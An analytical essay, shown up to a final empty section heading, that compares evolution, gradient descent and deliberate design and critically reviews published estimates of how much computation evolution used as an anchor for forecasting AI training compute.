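# Does Evolution's Route to Intelligence Tell Us What AI Will Cost? Natural Selection, Gradient Methods and Deliberate Design Compared

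## The argument from evolution and the two kinds of search it compares

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, a process without foresight or plan. Since at least the 1970s, some AI researchers and philosophers have drawn encouragement from this, reasoning that if an unguided process could produce intelligence, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Some forecasters go further and estimate how much computation animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, then use the total as a guide to how much computing it might take to train an advanced AI.

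The unit in these estimates is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^20 FLOP in a day. Because the figures are huge and very uncertain, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is about 10^41 FLOP, which is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) larger than 10^38.

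### The inference from Moravec to Chalmers

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used natural history to argue that intelligence may be easier to build than people assume. Octopuses and squid are molluscs, and on his account their last common ancestor with the vertebrates was something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net. Their large brains and imaging eyes therefore evolved separately from ours. Crows and ravens do well on learning tasks that most mammals fail, using brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec thought that if intelligence had evolved several times, engineers could expect to match it "in short order". He compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before humans flew.

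The revised essay, Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, softened the timing and stated the underlying rule that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. Moravec reasoned that evolution and technology face the same obstacle, because the number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts, and that both overcome it by building in stages. For a device with twelve parts and ten options for each, searching all the combinations at once takes 10^12 trials, whereas settling the parts three at a time takes four rounds of 1,000 trials, plus some overall planning. He regarded cultural and biological evolution as essentially the same process of trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them, with culture working orders of magnitude faster. Two decades later, Moravec (1998)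 estimated that computers' capacity to handle information was growing about ten million times as fast as that of nervous systems had in evolution. That estimate compares hardware growth and does not show how much searching either process needs.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply dated seventeen days after the original essay, doubts that a billionfold increase in computing power would be enough without new ideas, and suggests that existing computers might already be enough if programmed well. It also objects to Moravec's argument that neural networks are promising because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This gives engineers options that evolution never had, but Moravec's rule needs the converse, that designers can reach whatever evolution can reach. He mostly asserted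 this without showing it, and if the rule is about what technology could actually build in 1978, any bacterium is a counterexample, because nobody could build one then.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, people can produce AI before long. He concluded that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters such as disasters or a decision not to proceed. By "before long" he meant within centuries, a much more cautious timescale than Moravec's. Chalmers noted that a critic could still object that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate. He therefore reworded the first premise to specify that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to deny that premise. He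 claimed only a prima facie case and did not commit to one route to AI, listing artificial evolution, machine learning, brain emulation and direct programming as separate possibilities.

### Two versions of the argument

Leaving the route open hides an ambiguity. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a philosophical study of these arguments, separated two versions. Their *argument from problem difficulty* runs roughly as follows:

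1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

This argument uses evolution as evidence about the task of designing intelligence. If a blind process found a good design, such designs cannot be very rare or well hidden, and engineers can search for them by any method.

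The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as produced human intelligence. Engineers would then get intelligence by rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom thought that even another century of Moore's law, the historical trend of rapid growth in computer power, would not provide enough computation for a straightforward rerun. This version therefore depends on a more efficient search, and they could not say how much computation that would save.

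Both versions need step 2, but the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak support for it on its own. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about reasoning from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, existing at all is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers, so the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis has negligible probability almost regardless of the other evidence. Under the main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", every one of them finds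 intelligence in its own ancestry, so finding it there does not support step 2.

Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own lineage, but they need not find it in others, such as those of Moravec's octopuses and crows. Shulman and Bostrom therefore took such cases as evidence that evolving complex animal brains from simple nervous systems isn't extremely difficult. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons, because the animals' common ancestor already had them. On their account, neurons evolved only once and might have required extraordinary luck. The evidence also doesn't cover the step from crow-level to human intelligence.

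Even if AI developers work in a way quite unlike natural selection, the argument from evolutionary algorithms survives, because its engineers are assumed to copy evolution. A shortage of computing power is the greater threat to it. The difference in method matters for step 3 of the argument from problem difficulty. That step is safe if engineers' methods can do everything that blind variation does and more, but it needs separate support if they are good at some things and bad at others. Shulman and Bostrom recognized that this support has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They added that anyone with enough confidence in engineers' ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument in the first place.

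Forecasts of training compute use both versions. They base their estimate on the compute needed to rerun evolution, and they rely on the argument about difficulty to justify considering other methods. Combining the two makes some sense because a rerun would remain available as a fallback, so a better method could only reduce the compute needed, provided that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough (step 2). The size of the reduction depends on how the two kinds of search compare.

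### Natural selection and gradient descent as searches

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. In a large asexual population, a variant that leaves 1% more offspring than the rest needs about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. This process can be viewed as a search over possible genomes. Mutation, together with recombination in sexual species, supplies the candidates, and reproductive success is the fitness function, the rule that scores them. Mutations do not arise because they would be useful. What happens to an animal during its life affects selection only through how many descendants the animal and its relatives leave.

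Developers of modern AI mostly train neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, but two are enough to show how training works. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *a*, then multiplies the result by *b*. The input is 1 and the correct output is 6. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The error, measured as the square of this shortfall, is 16.

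Gradient descent first calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error. A small increase in *a* lowers the error at a rate of 16 per unit, and a small increase in *b* lowers it at a rate of 8 per unit. Those two rates, with their signs, make up the gradient. The method then moves both parameters at once in the direction that lowers the error, each in proportion to its rate. With a step size of 0.05, *a* rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and *b* rises by 0.4 to 2.4. The output is now 4.32 and the error about 2.8. A second step brings the output to about 5.95 and the error to roughly 0.002.

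One way to find the rates is to nudge each parameter separately and rerun the network, which takes an extra run per parameter. Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the error. The output is 4 too low, so with a squared error, raising the output lowers the error at a rate of 8. The output is *b* times an intermediate value, which is currently 1, so raising *b* raises the output by the same amount, and the rate for *b* is also 8. Because *b* is 2, raising the intermediate value raises the output by twice as much, which gives a rate of 16. The input is 1, so *a* has that same rate. The calculation reuses each result in the next step back, so even in a network with billions of parameters, finding every rate takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

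An evolutionary algorithm can work on the same problem without these rates. It copies the parent (1, 2) with random changes, perhaps into (1.3, 1.9), (0.8, 2.4), (1.2, 2.3) and (0.9, 1.7), whose errors are about 12.5, 16.6, 10.5 and 20.0. The algorithm keeps the third candidate, discards the others, and makes new random changes to it. In the first candidate, the rise in *a* helped and the fall in *b* hurt, but the algorithm has only the combined score, so it cannot keep one change and undo the other. More elaborate versions recombine good candidates or average over many of them, but they still use only scores.

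With two parameters this hardly matters, but the gap can widen as the number of parameters grows. Gradient descent, however, requires that the error change smoothly with the parameters and that the programmer be able to trace the calculation linking them. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a way to score candidates, so it can work with a score that has no useful slope, such as whether a program crashes.

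### Outer search and inner learning

Intelligence developed through two processes, one nested in the other, which the comparison so far has not separated. Evolution, the outer process, searched over genomes and found some that guide the growth of a brain that can learn. The inner process is the learning that each brain does during its lifetime. Genes do not pass what it learns to the next generation, though teaching may.

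Turing (1950) proposed the same division for machines. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

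The training of a present-day language model is harder to place in this scheme. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early years, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* in October 2025. Karpathy called pre-training, the stage in which gradient descent fits a network to predict the next fragment of Internet text, "crappy evolution". In his view, it gives the network built-in knowledge and ability, somewhat as evolution equips a newborn zebra to run within minutes. Patel objected that about three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse in a brain. He argued that evolution is closer to finding the algorithm that does the lifetime learning than to supplying the knowledge. Karpathy accepted the point about DNA, but answered that pre-training both stores knowledge and builds circuits that let the model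 pick up new patterns from the text it is processing.

So there are two defensible mappings. In one, training corresponds to a lifetime's learning, and the outer search is researchers trying out network designs and training methods. In the other, training corresponds to evolution, and the inner learning is what a finished model does with the text a user gives it. The choice of mapping shifts the biological benchmark for a training run by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately generous figure for evolution, 10^25 neurons running for a billion years, comes to about 3 × 10^21 times the activity of one human brain of 10^11 neurons over thirty years.

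The choice also determines how much we can conclude from the efficiency of gradient descent. If training corresponds to evolution, gradient descent directly replaces natural selection, and the comparison between the two methods is central. If training corresponds to a lifetime, gradient descent replaces whatever brains do when they learn, and the counterpart of evolution is research. Researchers choosing between network designs usually have no gradient to follow. Like Turing's experimenter, they rely on insight and trial runs.

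People who stress how differently evolution and engineers work may be making either of two claims. One is that engineered search does the same job more efficiently. Moravec's picture of a single process running at two speeds is an example, and anyone who accepts it can treat evolution's total as an upper limit and reduce it by some factor. The other claim is that the two processes are too different for either to be a guide to the other. Karpathy leaned towards this view when he said that brains came from a very different process and that he hesitated to take inspiration from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's use of evolution is similar. On this view, there is no factor to look for, and evolution's total gives no reason to expect the cost of AI to be either high or low.

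The two claims call for different evidence. To test for greater efficiency, one can set both kinds of search the same task and count the FLOP each uses. To test whether they are comparable, one has to ask what each can reach and whether their products are alike. The claims cannot both be true of the same task, since the compute two searches use can be compared only if both can do the task. They could still hold for different parts of the work. Gradient descent might need far less compute than selection to tune a network's parameters, while the two might not be comparable at inventing the learning system itself.

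## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

To show that engineers can do evolution's work with less computation, we need an estimate of how much evolution used. Nobody can measure this, so the published estimates multiply guesses about how many animals lived, for how long, and how much computation their nervous systems did. These estimates range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP.

### Counting nervous systems

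Cotra estimated the computation in all animal brains from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. She multiplied three rough numbers: 10^16 seconds of evolution, 10^21 animals alive at any one time, and 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal. Together the animals perform 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

The first number comes from the date at which animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds. The other two describe nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. The laboratory species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to roughly one operation per second per synapse. She used worms to represent the average ancestor because big brains were rare for most of the period. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP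 per second each would total 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, a little less than the nematodes, but Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at fewer than 10^7. A population that size would add at most a thousandth of the worms' total, so nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP is worm-level activity.

Cotra used this total to represent the hypothesis that engineers' network designs and training methods, as of 2020, are about as efficient as natural selection. On this hypothesis, training an AI means rediscovering some critical ability that evolution had to find, such as learning from few examples. The search would start from something as crude as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells, and nothing researchers know would make it much shorter. Cotra doubted that this was the best guide to training compute. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological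 Anchors Report*, an unpolished draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, describe the total as a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement is probably lower.

Cotra then turned the single figure into a probability distribution to reflect her uncertainty about each input and about how machine-learning systems compare with brains. She widened it further, giving it a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. She saw ways to improve on natural selection, which were a reason to lower the middle of the distribution, but she kept it at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted, such as the evolution of the precursors of neurons. For the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might even take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She did not estimate the size of either adjustment.

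Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that there were 10^19 insects and that each had 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does. This figure was deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They multiplied the resulting 10^24 neurons by ten to account for crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year. The simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, so each second the computer would have to simulate the equivalent of 10^34 seconds of one neuron's activity.

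The amount of arithmetic the simulation takes depends on the model of the neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments add another three or four orders of magnitude. Models that lump neurons together can take two or three orders of magnitude fewer than the simple model. Simulating one neuron therefore takes between 1 and about 10^10 FLOP per simulated second, and the computer must perform 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second.

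The paper prints the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure agrees with the stated inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. The lower figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed, a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, a century adds about fifteen orders of magnitude. That would have taken the fastest supercomputer of the time from 10^16 FLOP per second to 10^31, the printed minimum.

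These figures are speeds, while Cotra's 10^41 is a total, so they can't be compared directly. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the recalculated range converts to a total of 3 × 10^41 to roughly 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The printed minimum would convert to 3 × 10^38 FLOP.) With the simple 1,000-FLOP neuron, the total is 3 × 10^44 FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's.

The gap between the two estimates comes from three assumptions. A *C. elegans* worm has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each counted as about 30 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons, about thirty times as much computation per neuron, and a period three times as long. The FLOP per second assigned to each neuron matters much more than the populations and dates, and can change the answer by ten orders of magnitude. Better zoology would not settle that figure, because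 Ahuja and Schmidt cite estimates for the human brain alone that range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

Both counts also start with neurons, which leaves out most of the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom defended this by arguing that an engineer with electric power doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. They acknowledged Eric Baum's objection that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons, because the way genomes are organized is valuable for evolutionary search. If he is right, evolution had already made some of the necessary discoveries by the point where the counts start.

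### Adding a world for the animals to live in

Sempere argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation of evolution must include the environment as well as the brains, because a neuron's activity depends on what reaches the animal's senses. He gave the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which needs both a network and a board whose state changes with each move. In a review of Cotra's report, summarized by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin made a similar point and added that the simulated brains need bodies, or at least sensors and limbs, to connect them to their world. She thought that simulating the environment and bodies could take up a significant share of the total computation, but gave no figure.

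Sempere offered two reference points: the computer game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a simulation of the whole Earth with an atmosphere as detailed as those in weather research. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that, over a billion years, the game would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP and an atmospheric simulation would add 4 × 10^29. The second figure is an overestimate, because they counted the hardware as if it ran in real time, although the simulation they used covers a day of weather in about 25 minutes. Even so, it is a few trillionths of 10^41.

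Neither of these worlds could support 10^21 interacting animals, so the comparison understates the problem. The reply to Sempere works better if it starts from the computing budget. Simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Suppose the environment gets half as much, 5 × 10^24. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets 10^10 FLOP per simulated second, and each plot of ten metres by ten gets 10^12, enough for the detailed physics that a good graphics card computes. The total rises by only 50%, which is negligible in an estimate whose author allows for errors of several orders of magnitude. Moving objects between plots and keeping the whole planet consistent would require some further computation.

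This works because all the animals share one world. Dividing the same amount of computation among 10^21 worms gives each worm 5,000 FLOP per second, less than its nervous system uses. If every worm needed its surroundings computed separately at 10^11 FLOP per second, the environment would take 10^32 FLOP per simulated second and 10^48 in total, seven orders of magnitude more than the neurons. The correction is therefore either negligible or enormous, depending on how detailed the environment must be at the scale of a worm for selection to work.

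Nobody has shown how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to specify the least detailed world in which it might, and gave up. They considered including only what the animals could perceive, but that would leave out microbes, which animals can't see but which have strongly influenced evolution. Shulman and Bostrom suspected that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, in which case the world could be very simple. They also considered putting the evolving brains in robots, so that physics wouldn't have to be simulated. But robots operate in real time, so important steps might take millions of years.

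*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering moose, goes much further and rejects counting neurons at all. It argues that counting the brain's operations makes sense when a person learns, because learning changes the brain, but evolution changes DNA. An animal's neurons affect its DNA's future only by affecting whether the animal survives and breeds, and the same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. The post concludes that a true upper bound requires simulating everything at the level of molecules. It assumes one operation per atom per second, 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and the usual 10^16 seconds, which multiply to 10^60 operations. The post prints 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but its inputs give 10^44 atoms, and Ahuja and Schmidt treat the printed total as a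 typing error.

The premise about DNA is right and shows that neural activity has no special status in natural selection, but it doesn't show that a simulation needs every atom. A simulated animal has to die if its heart fails, but a few numbers can represent the heart. The inputs are also implausible. The atmosphere alone has more than 10^44 atoms, so the factor of 10^6 is too small to cover even the air, and one operation per second is far too few for an atom that interacts with its neighbours. The author saw little reason to think that AI developers would reach this bound, since they have human brains to learn from. As an upper bound, 10^60 might be safe, but it is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

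### Bounding the total by energy

Ege Erdil based an estimate on energy rather than on worms or neurons. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, and it is proportional to temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth absorbs and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, so if all of that energy went into computing at the limit, the planet could erase about 10^47 bits a year.

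Erdil then reduced this figure in four steps, as Ahuja and Schmidt report them:

- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
- Physical systems work well above the theoretical minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3, which removes two.

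Erdil arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The steps add up to between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning allows anything from 10^43 to 10^46, and his choice is towards the upper end. In his post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he argued that a loose bound is easier to justify than a tight one when nobody understands the underlying process well. Physicists know the energy budget accurately, but nobody knows the number of nematodes in the Cambrian with similar accuracy.

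Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound. Nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth warms rock, water and air, so they assumed that a joule used by a human produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight. They replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of the human body, based on a person's daily calories, in one method and with that of the human brain in a second. They report upper bounds of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP with the first method and 6 × 10^40 with the second. Cotra's 10^41 is a central estimate, so people who cite the lower figure as a corrected version of hers are comparing it with an upper bound. The draft's best guesses are 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37, more than three orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate.

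The method they describe does not produce these numbers, though. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second works out to 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying that by a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, 4 × 10^33 joules, gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Even the lowest brain estimate they cite, 10^12 FLOP per second, gives 2 × 10^44 FLOP. Their spreadsheet must include a further reduction of several orders of magnitude that their explanation leaves out. Until someone accounts for it, the revision is weak evidence that Cotra's figure is too high.

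By Erdil's bound, the Earth's energy could power at most 10^47 erasures a year, or 10^56 over a billion years, even if the computer ran at the temperature of deep space and wasted no energy. The molecular estimate for simulating the atoms is higher, at 10^60 operations. Evolution itself needed only the available energy because nothing had to calculate how the atoms would behave, and a computer that simulates a physical process may use far more energy than the process does.

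### Correcting for luck

All these totals describe one planet where intelligence appeared, and observers could not have found themselves on any other kind. Erdil's post quantifies this observation selection effect. If an Earth's worth of evolution produces intelligence only with probability *p*, a bound meant to guarantee success has to be divided by *p*. With *p* at 10^-20, Cotra's 10^41 becomes 10^61. Neither the population counts nor the energy budget shows what *p* is.

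Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption has little reason to worry about a minute *p*, because the assumption favors worlds with many observers and so all but rules it out. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a few civilizations could spread and fill the available space with observers. But anyone who accepts the assumption and gives any nonzero initial probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that the world is like that. Readers who find that hard to accept have a reason to distrust the assumption here as well.

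Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence has to come from things that observers were not bound to see. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which human ancestors did not need. Suppose it is equally likely at the outset that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then favours the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants counts as evidence for the same reason. Humans last shared an ancestor with octopuses at least 560 million years ago, with crows about 300 million years ago and with elephants about 100 million years ago.

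The strength of the inference depends on what these animals share with us. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The ancestral nervous system could likewise have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible and took extraordinary luck to arise. Crow intelligence may also be a kind that doesn't extend to human level, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general ability. In slides on the same question, Shulman listed three possibilities that remain open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or it is a hard step beyond crows and chimpanzees, or observers necessarily descend from an ancestor whose brain design happened to be easy to extend. The absence of a second species at human level does little to distinguish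 between them, because the first such species tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals extinct.

The timing of evolution gives a second kind of evidence, through a model that the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson developed. In Hanson's illustration, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about the attempts that succeed. In those, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour on average, because attempts in which they took too long failed. The time left over at the end also averages about a quarter of an hour.

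In evolution, a "hard step" is one whose expected time exceeds the period for which the planet is habitable. If there were *n* hard steps, the chance that the last one finishes within the first fraction *x* of that period is *x*^*n*. Life on Earth probably has about a billion years left, so humans appeared after roughly 80% of the period. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing by then is 0.8^7, or 21%, so humans would be only somewhat early. With twenty, the chance is about 1%, so a long series of extremely lucky steps is unlikely. The model cannot show that each step was only slightly hard, because it gives the same result whether a step's expected time is ten billion years or a trillion.

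Erdil used the same model to estimate the correction. If intelligence needs *N* hard steps, the chance of completing them on one planet grows as the *N*th power of the time available. Doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^*N*, so one long run is much more likely to succeed than the same total time split across many planets. He took a chance of about 10^-20 per planet over ten billion years from Hanson's work on why no aliens are visible. Evolution would need 10^(20/*N*) times as long to reach roughly even odds. The correction is therefore 20 orders of magnitude for one hard step, 10 for two steps, and 2 for ten steps. With ten steps, searching 10^20 planets gives no better odds than searching one planet for a hundred times as long.

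Erdil gives Hanson's estimate of *N* as about ten, while Ahuja and Schmidt give it as about six, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt also report Erdil's overall correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47. The formula gives a correction of slightly more than six orders of magnitude at *N* = 3 and about three at *N* = 6.

The correction could also be zero. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but apes became humans within the last ten million years or so. If that transition had been a hard step, the typical gap would be so short that Earth's history should contain something like a hundred hard steps, which the timing argument rules out. So if the difficult part of general intelligence lies in those last few million years, luck did not play a large part in it. This reply also affects the size of the anchor,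 though Erdil does not draw that implication. Ten million individuals at 10^15 FLOP per second for six million years perform about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. If only this recent part was difficult, the estimate needs a reason to include the worms' 10^41 FLOP. One possible reason is that the earlier evolution was necessary groundwork, but then luck in that groundwork matters again.

Even the upper end of the correction is valid only if more time makes the hard steps more likely to happen. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which it might not. In this case, nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but most designs can never support human-level intelligence, and the first design to appear takes over every niche. Most planets would then never produce such intelligence, however long evolution continued. A rerun of evolution would have to start again from before the first nervous systems, perhaps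 very many times, so Erdil's formula would understate the computation needed. Engineers could escape some of these dead ends by noticing them and changing the design.

### What evolution spent and what a rerun would cost

Several of these disagreements arise because people are estimating different things. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what it actually took evolution to produce human-level intelligence from what it would take people to simulate something like evolution with modern technology. They note that the critics they review do not draw this distinction explicitly.

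| Estimate | Total FLOP | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | Activity of nervous systems in the past |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | best guess 2 × 10^37, at most 2 × 10^40 (body-efficiency method) | Computation that the Earth's energy supported |
| Erdil | 10^45 | Generous limit on the same quantity |
| Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | Simulating the neurons again |
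| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected | 10^60 | Simulating every relevant atom |

Sempere's objection applies to the second question. Evolution took place in a physical world that did not have to be computed, so a count of the computation done by past nervous systems can correctly leave out the environment. Leaving it out becomes an error when forecasters use that count to estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, doubted that Cotra's hypothesis was about simulating evolution, since the hypothesis is only that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. On that reading, the estimate does not need to include the environment, but there is also no assurance that a rerun would work, and the hypothesis has to be justified by comparing the two kinds of search.

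A rerun could also take less computation than the original. Shulman and Bostrom point out that testing a design may take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life, and that people selecting deliberately for intelligence could skip much else that evolution did. Lin, however, noted that the designs evolution searched have feedback loops and a structure that changes during life, and she doubted that anyone could yet specify a space of artificial designs that includes their equivalents. If the space contains no workable design, the search will fail whether it uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^60.

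## What deliberate aims change

These estimates include everything animal nervous systems did, whether or not it contributed to the evolution of intelligence. Intelligence spread only where it helped animals leave more descendants. A search that scores candidates on intelligence itself should therefore need fewer trials.

Suppose a mutation improves an animal's learning enough to give it 1% more offspring, but the extra brain tissue needs food, and finding that food reduces its offspring by 0.9%. The net advantage is about 0.1%, so the mutation takes roughly 9,200 generations to spread from 1% to 99% of a large asexual population, ten times as long as it would if the tissue needed no extra food. If the reduction were 1.1%, the mutation would die out. An engineer who ignores the food and copies the better learners twice as often gets the same spread in about 13 generations.

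### Where natural selection wastes effort

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. One is that effort went into the chemistry of cells, which engineers can skip. But the published counts start with neurons, so they already exclude most of that effort, and a forecaster who begins from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP cannot deduct that part again.

Immunity is different, because immune systems and parasites kept adapting to each other throughout the history of nervous systems. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race: both sides keep changing just to hold their positions. When an infection kills a quick learner, its brain has done a lifetime of computation, but its death is almost no evidence of how good the brain was. An engineer can leave parasites out, which could save many trials, because the number needed to tell two designs apart grows with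 the square of the random variation in their scores. If removing irrelevant causes of death makes that variation ten times smaller, the engineer needs a hundred times fewer trials.

Brains also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) in *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on human enhancement. In newborns, the brain's share is about 60%. An engineer can supply the power and leave energy use out of the score. This helps only up to a point, since larger artificial networks also take more computation to train and run.

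In deadly environments, animals often die before they can benefit from better learning, which weakens selection for it. An engineer can let every candidate live long enough to use what it learns. Longer lives make each test more informative but also require more computation.

A search can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. Natural selection tends to leave a population there, because the forms between it and the better design have fewer offspring. An engineer who notices that progress has stopped can keep some low-scoring candidates for a while, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests so that each step towards the better design raises the score.

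Natural selection also keeps no record of failures, so mutations that have always killed their carriers keep occurring. An engineer can list them and never try them again. This probably saves little, because a mutation that kills an embryo before it has a brain adds almost nothing to a count of neural activity. If similar mutations tend to have similar effects, an engineer could save much more by fitting a statistical model to past results and testing only the changes it predicts will help. Gradients, where available, go further by giving a useful direction for every parameter at once.

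Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could plausibly save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they found no basis for estimating how many. It could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". On their inputs, rerunning evolution in one year requires a computer that performs 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude reduces this to between 10^9 and 10^19, and the fastest supercomputer of 2012, at 10^16, was fast enough for the lower part of that range. A saving of 5 reduces it to between 10^29 and 10^39. At the rate of hardware growth they assumed, computers would take about 90 years to reach the bottom of that range and about 150 to reach the top. The rerun might therefore have been feasible when they wrote, or might not be feasible until the second half of the twenty-second century.

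If we apply the three figures to Cotra's total instead, we get 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16 FLOP. The last is too low for any search that tests designs by letting human-sized brains live and learn. At 10^15 FLOP per second, one brain performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds and about 10^24 in thirty years. A search that runs even one brain to age thirty can therefore reduce Cotra's figure by at most 17 orders of magnitude. Larger reductions would require much shorter or simpler tests, and it is disputed whether such tests could identify a good learner.

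### When an engineer can expect to do better

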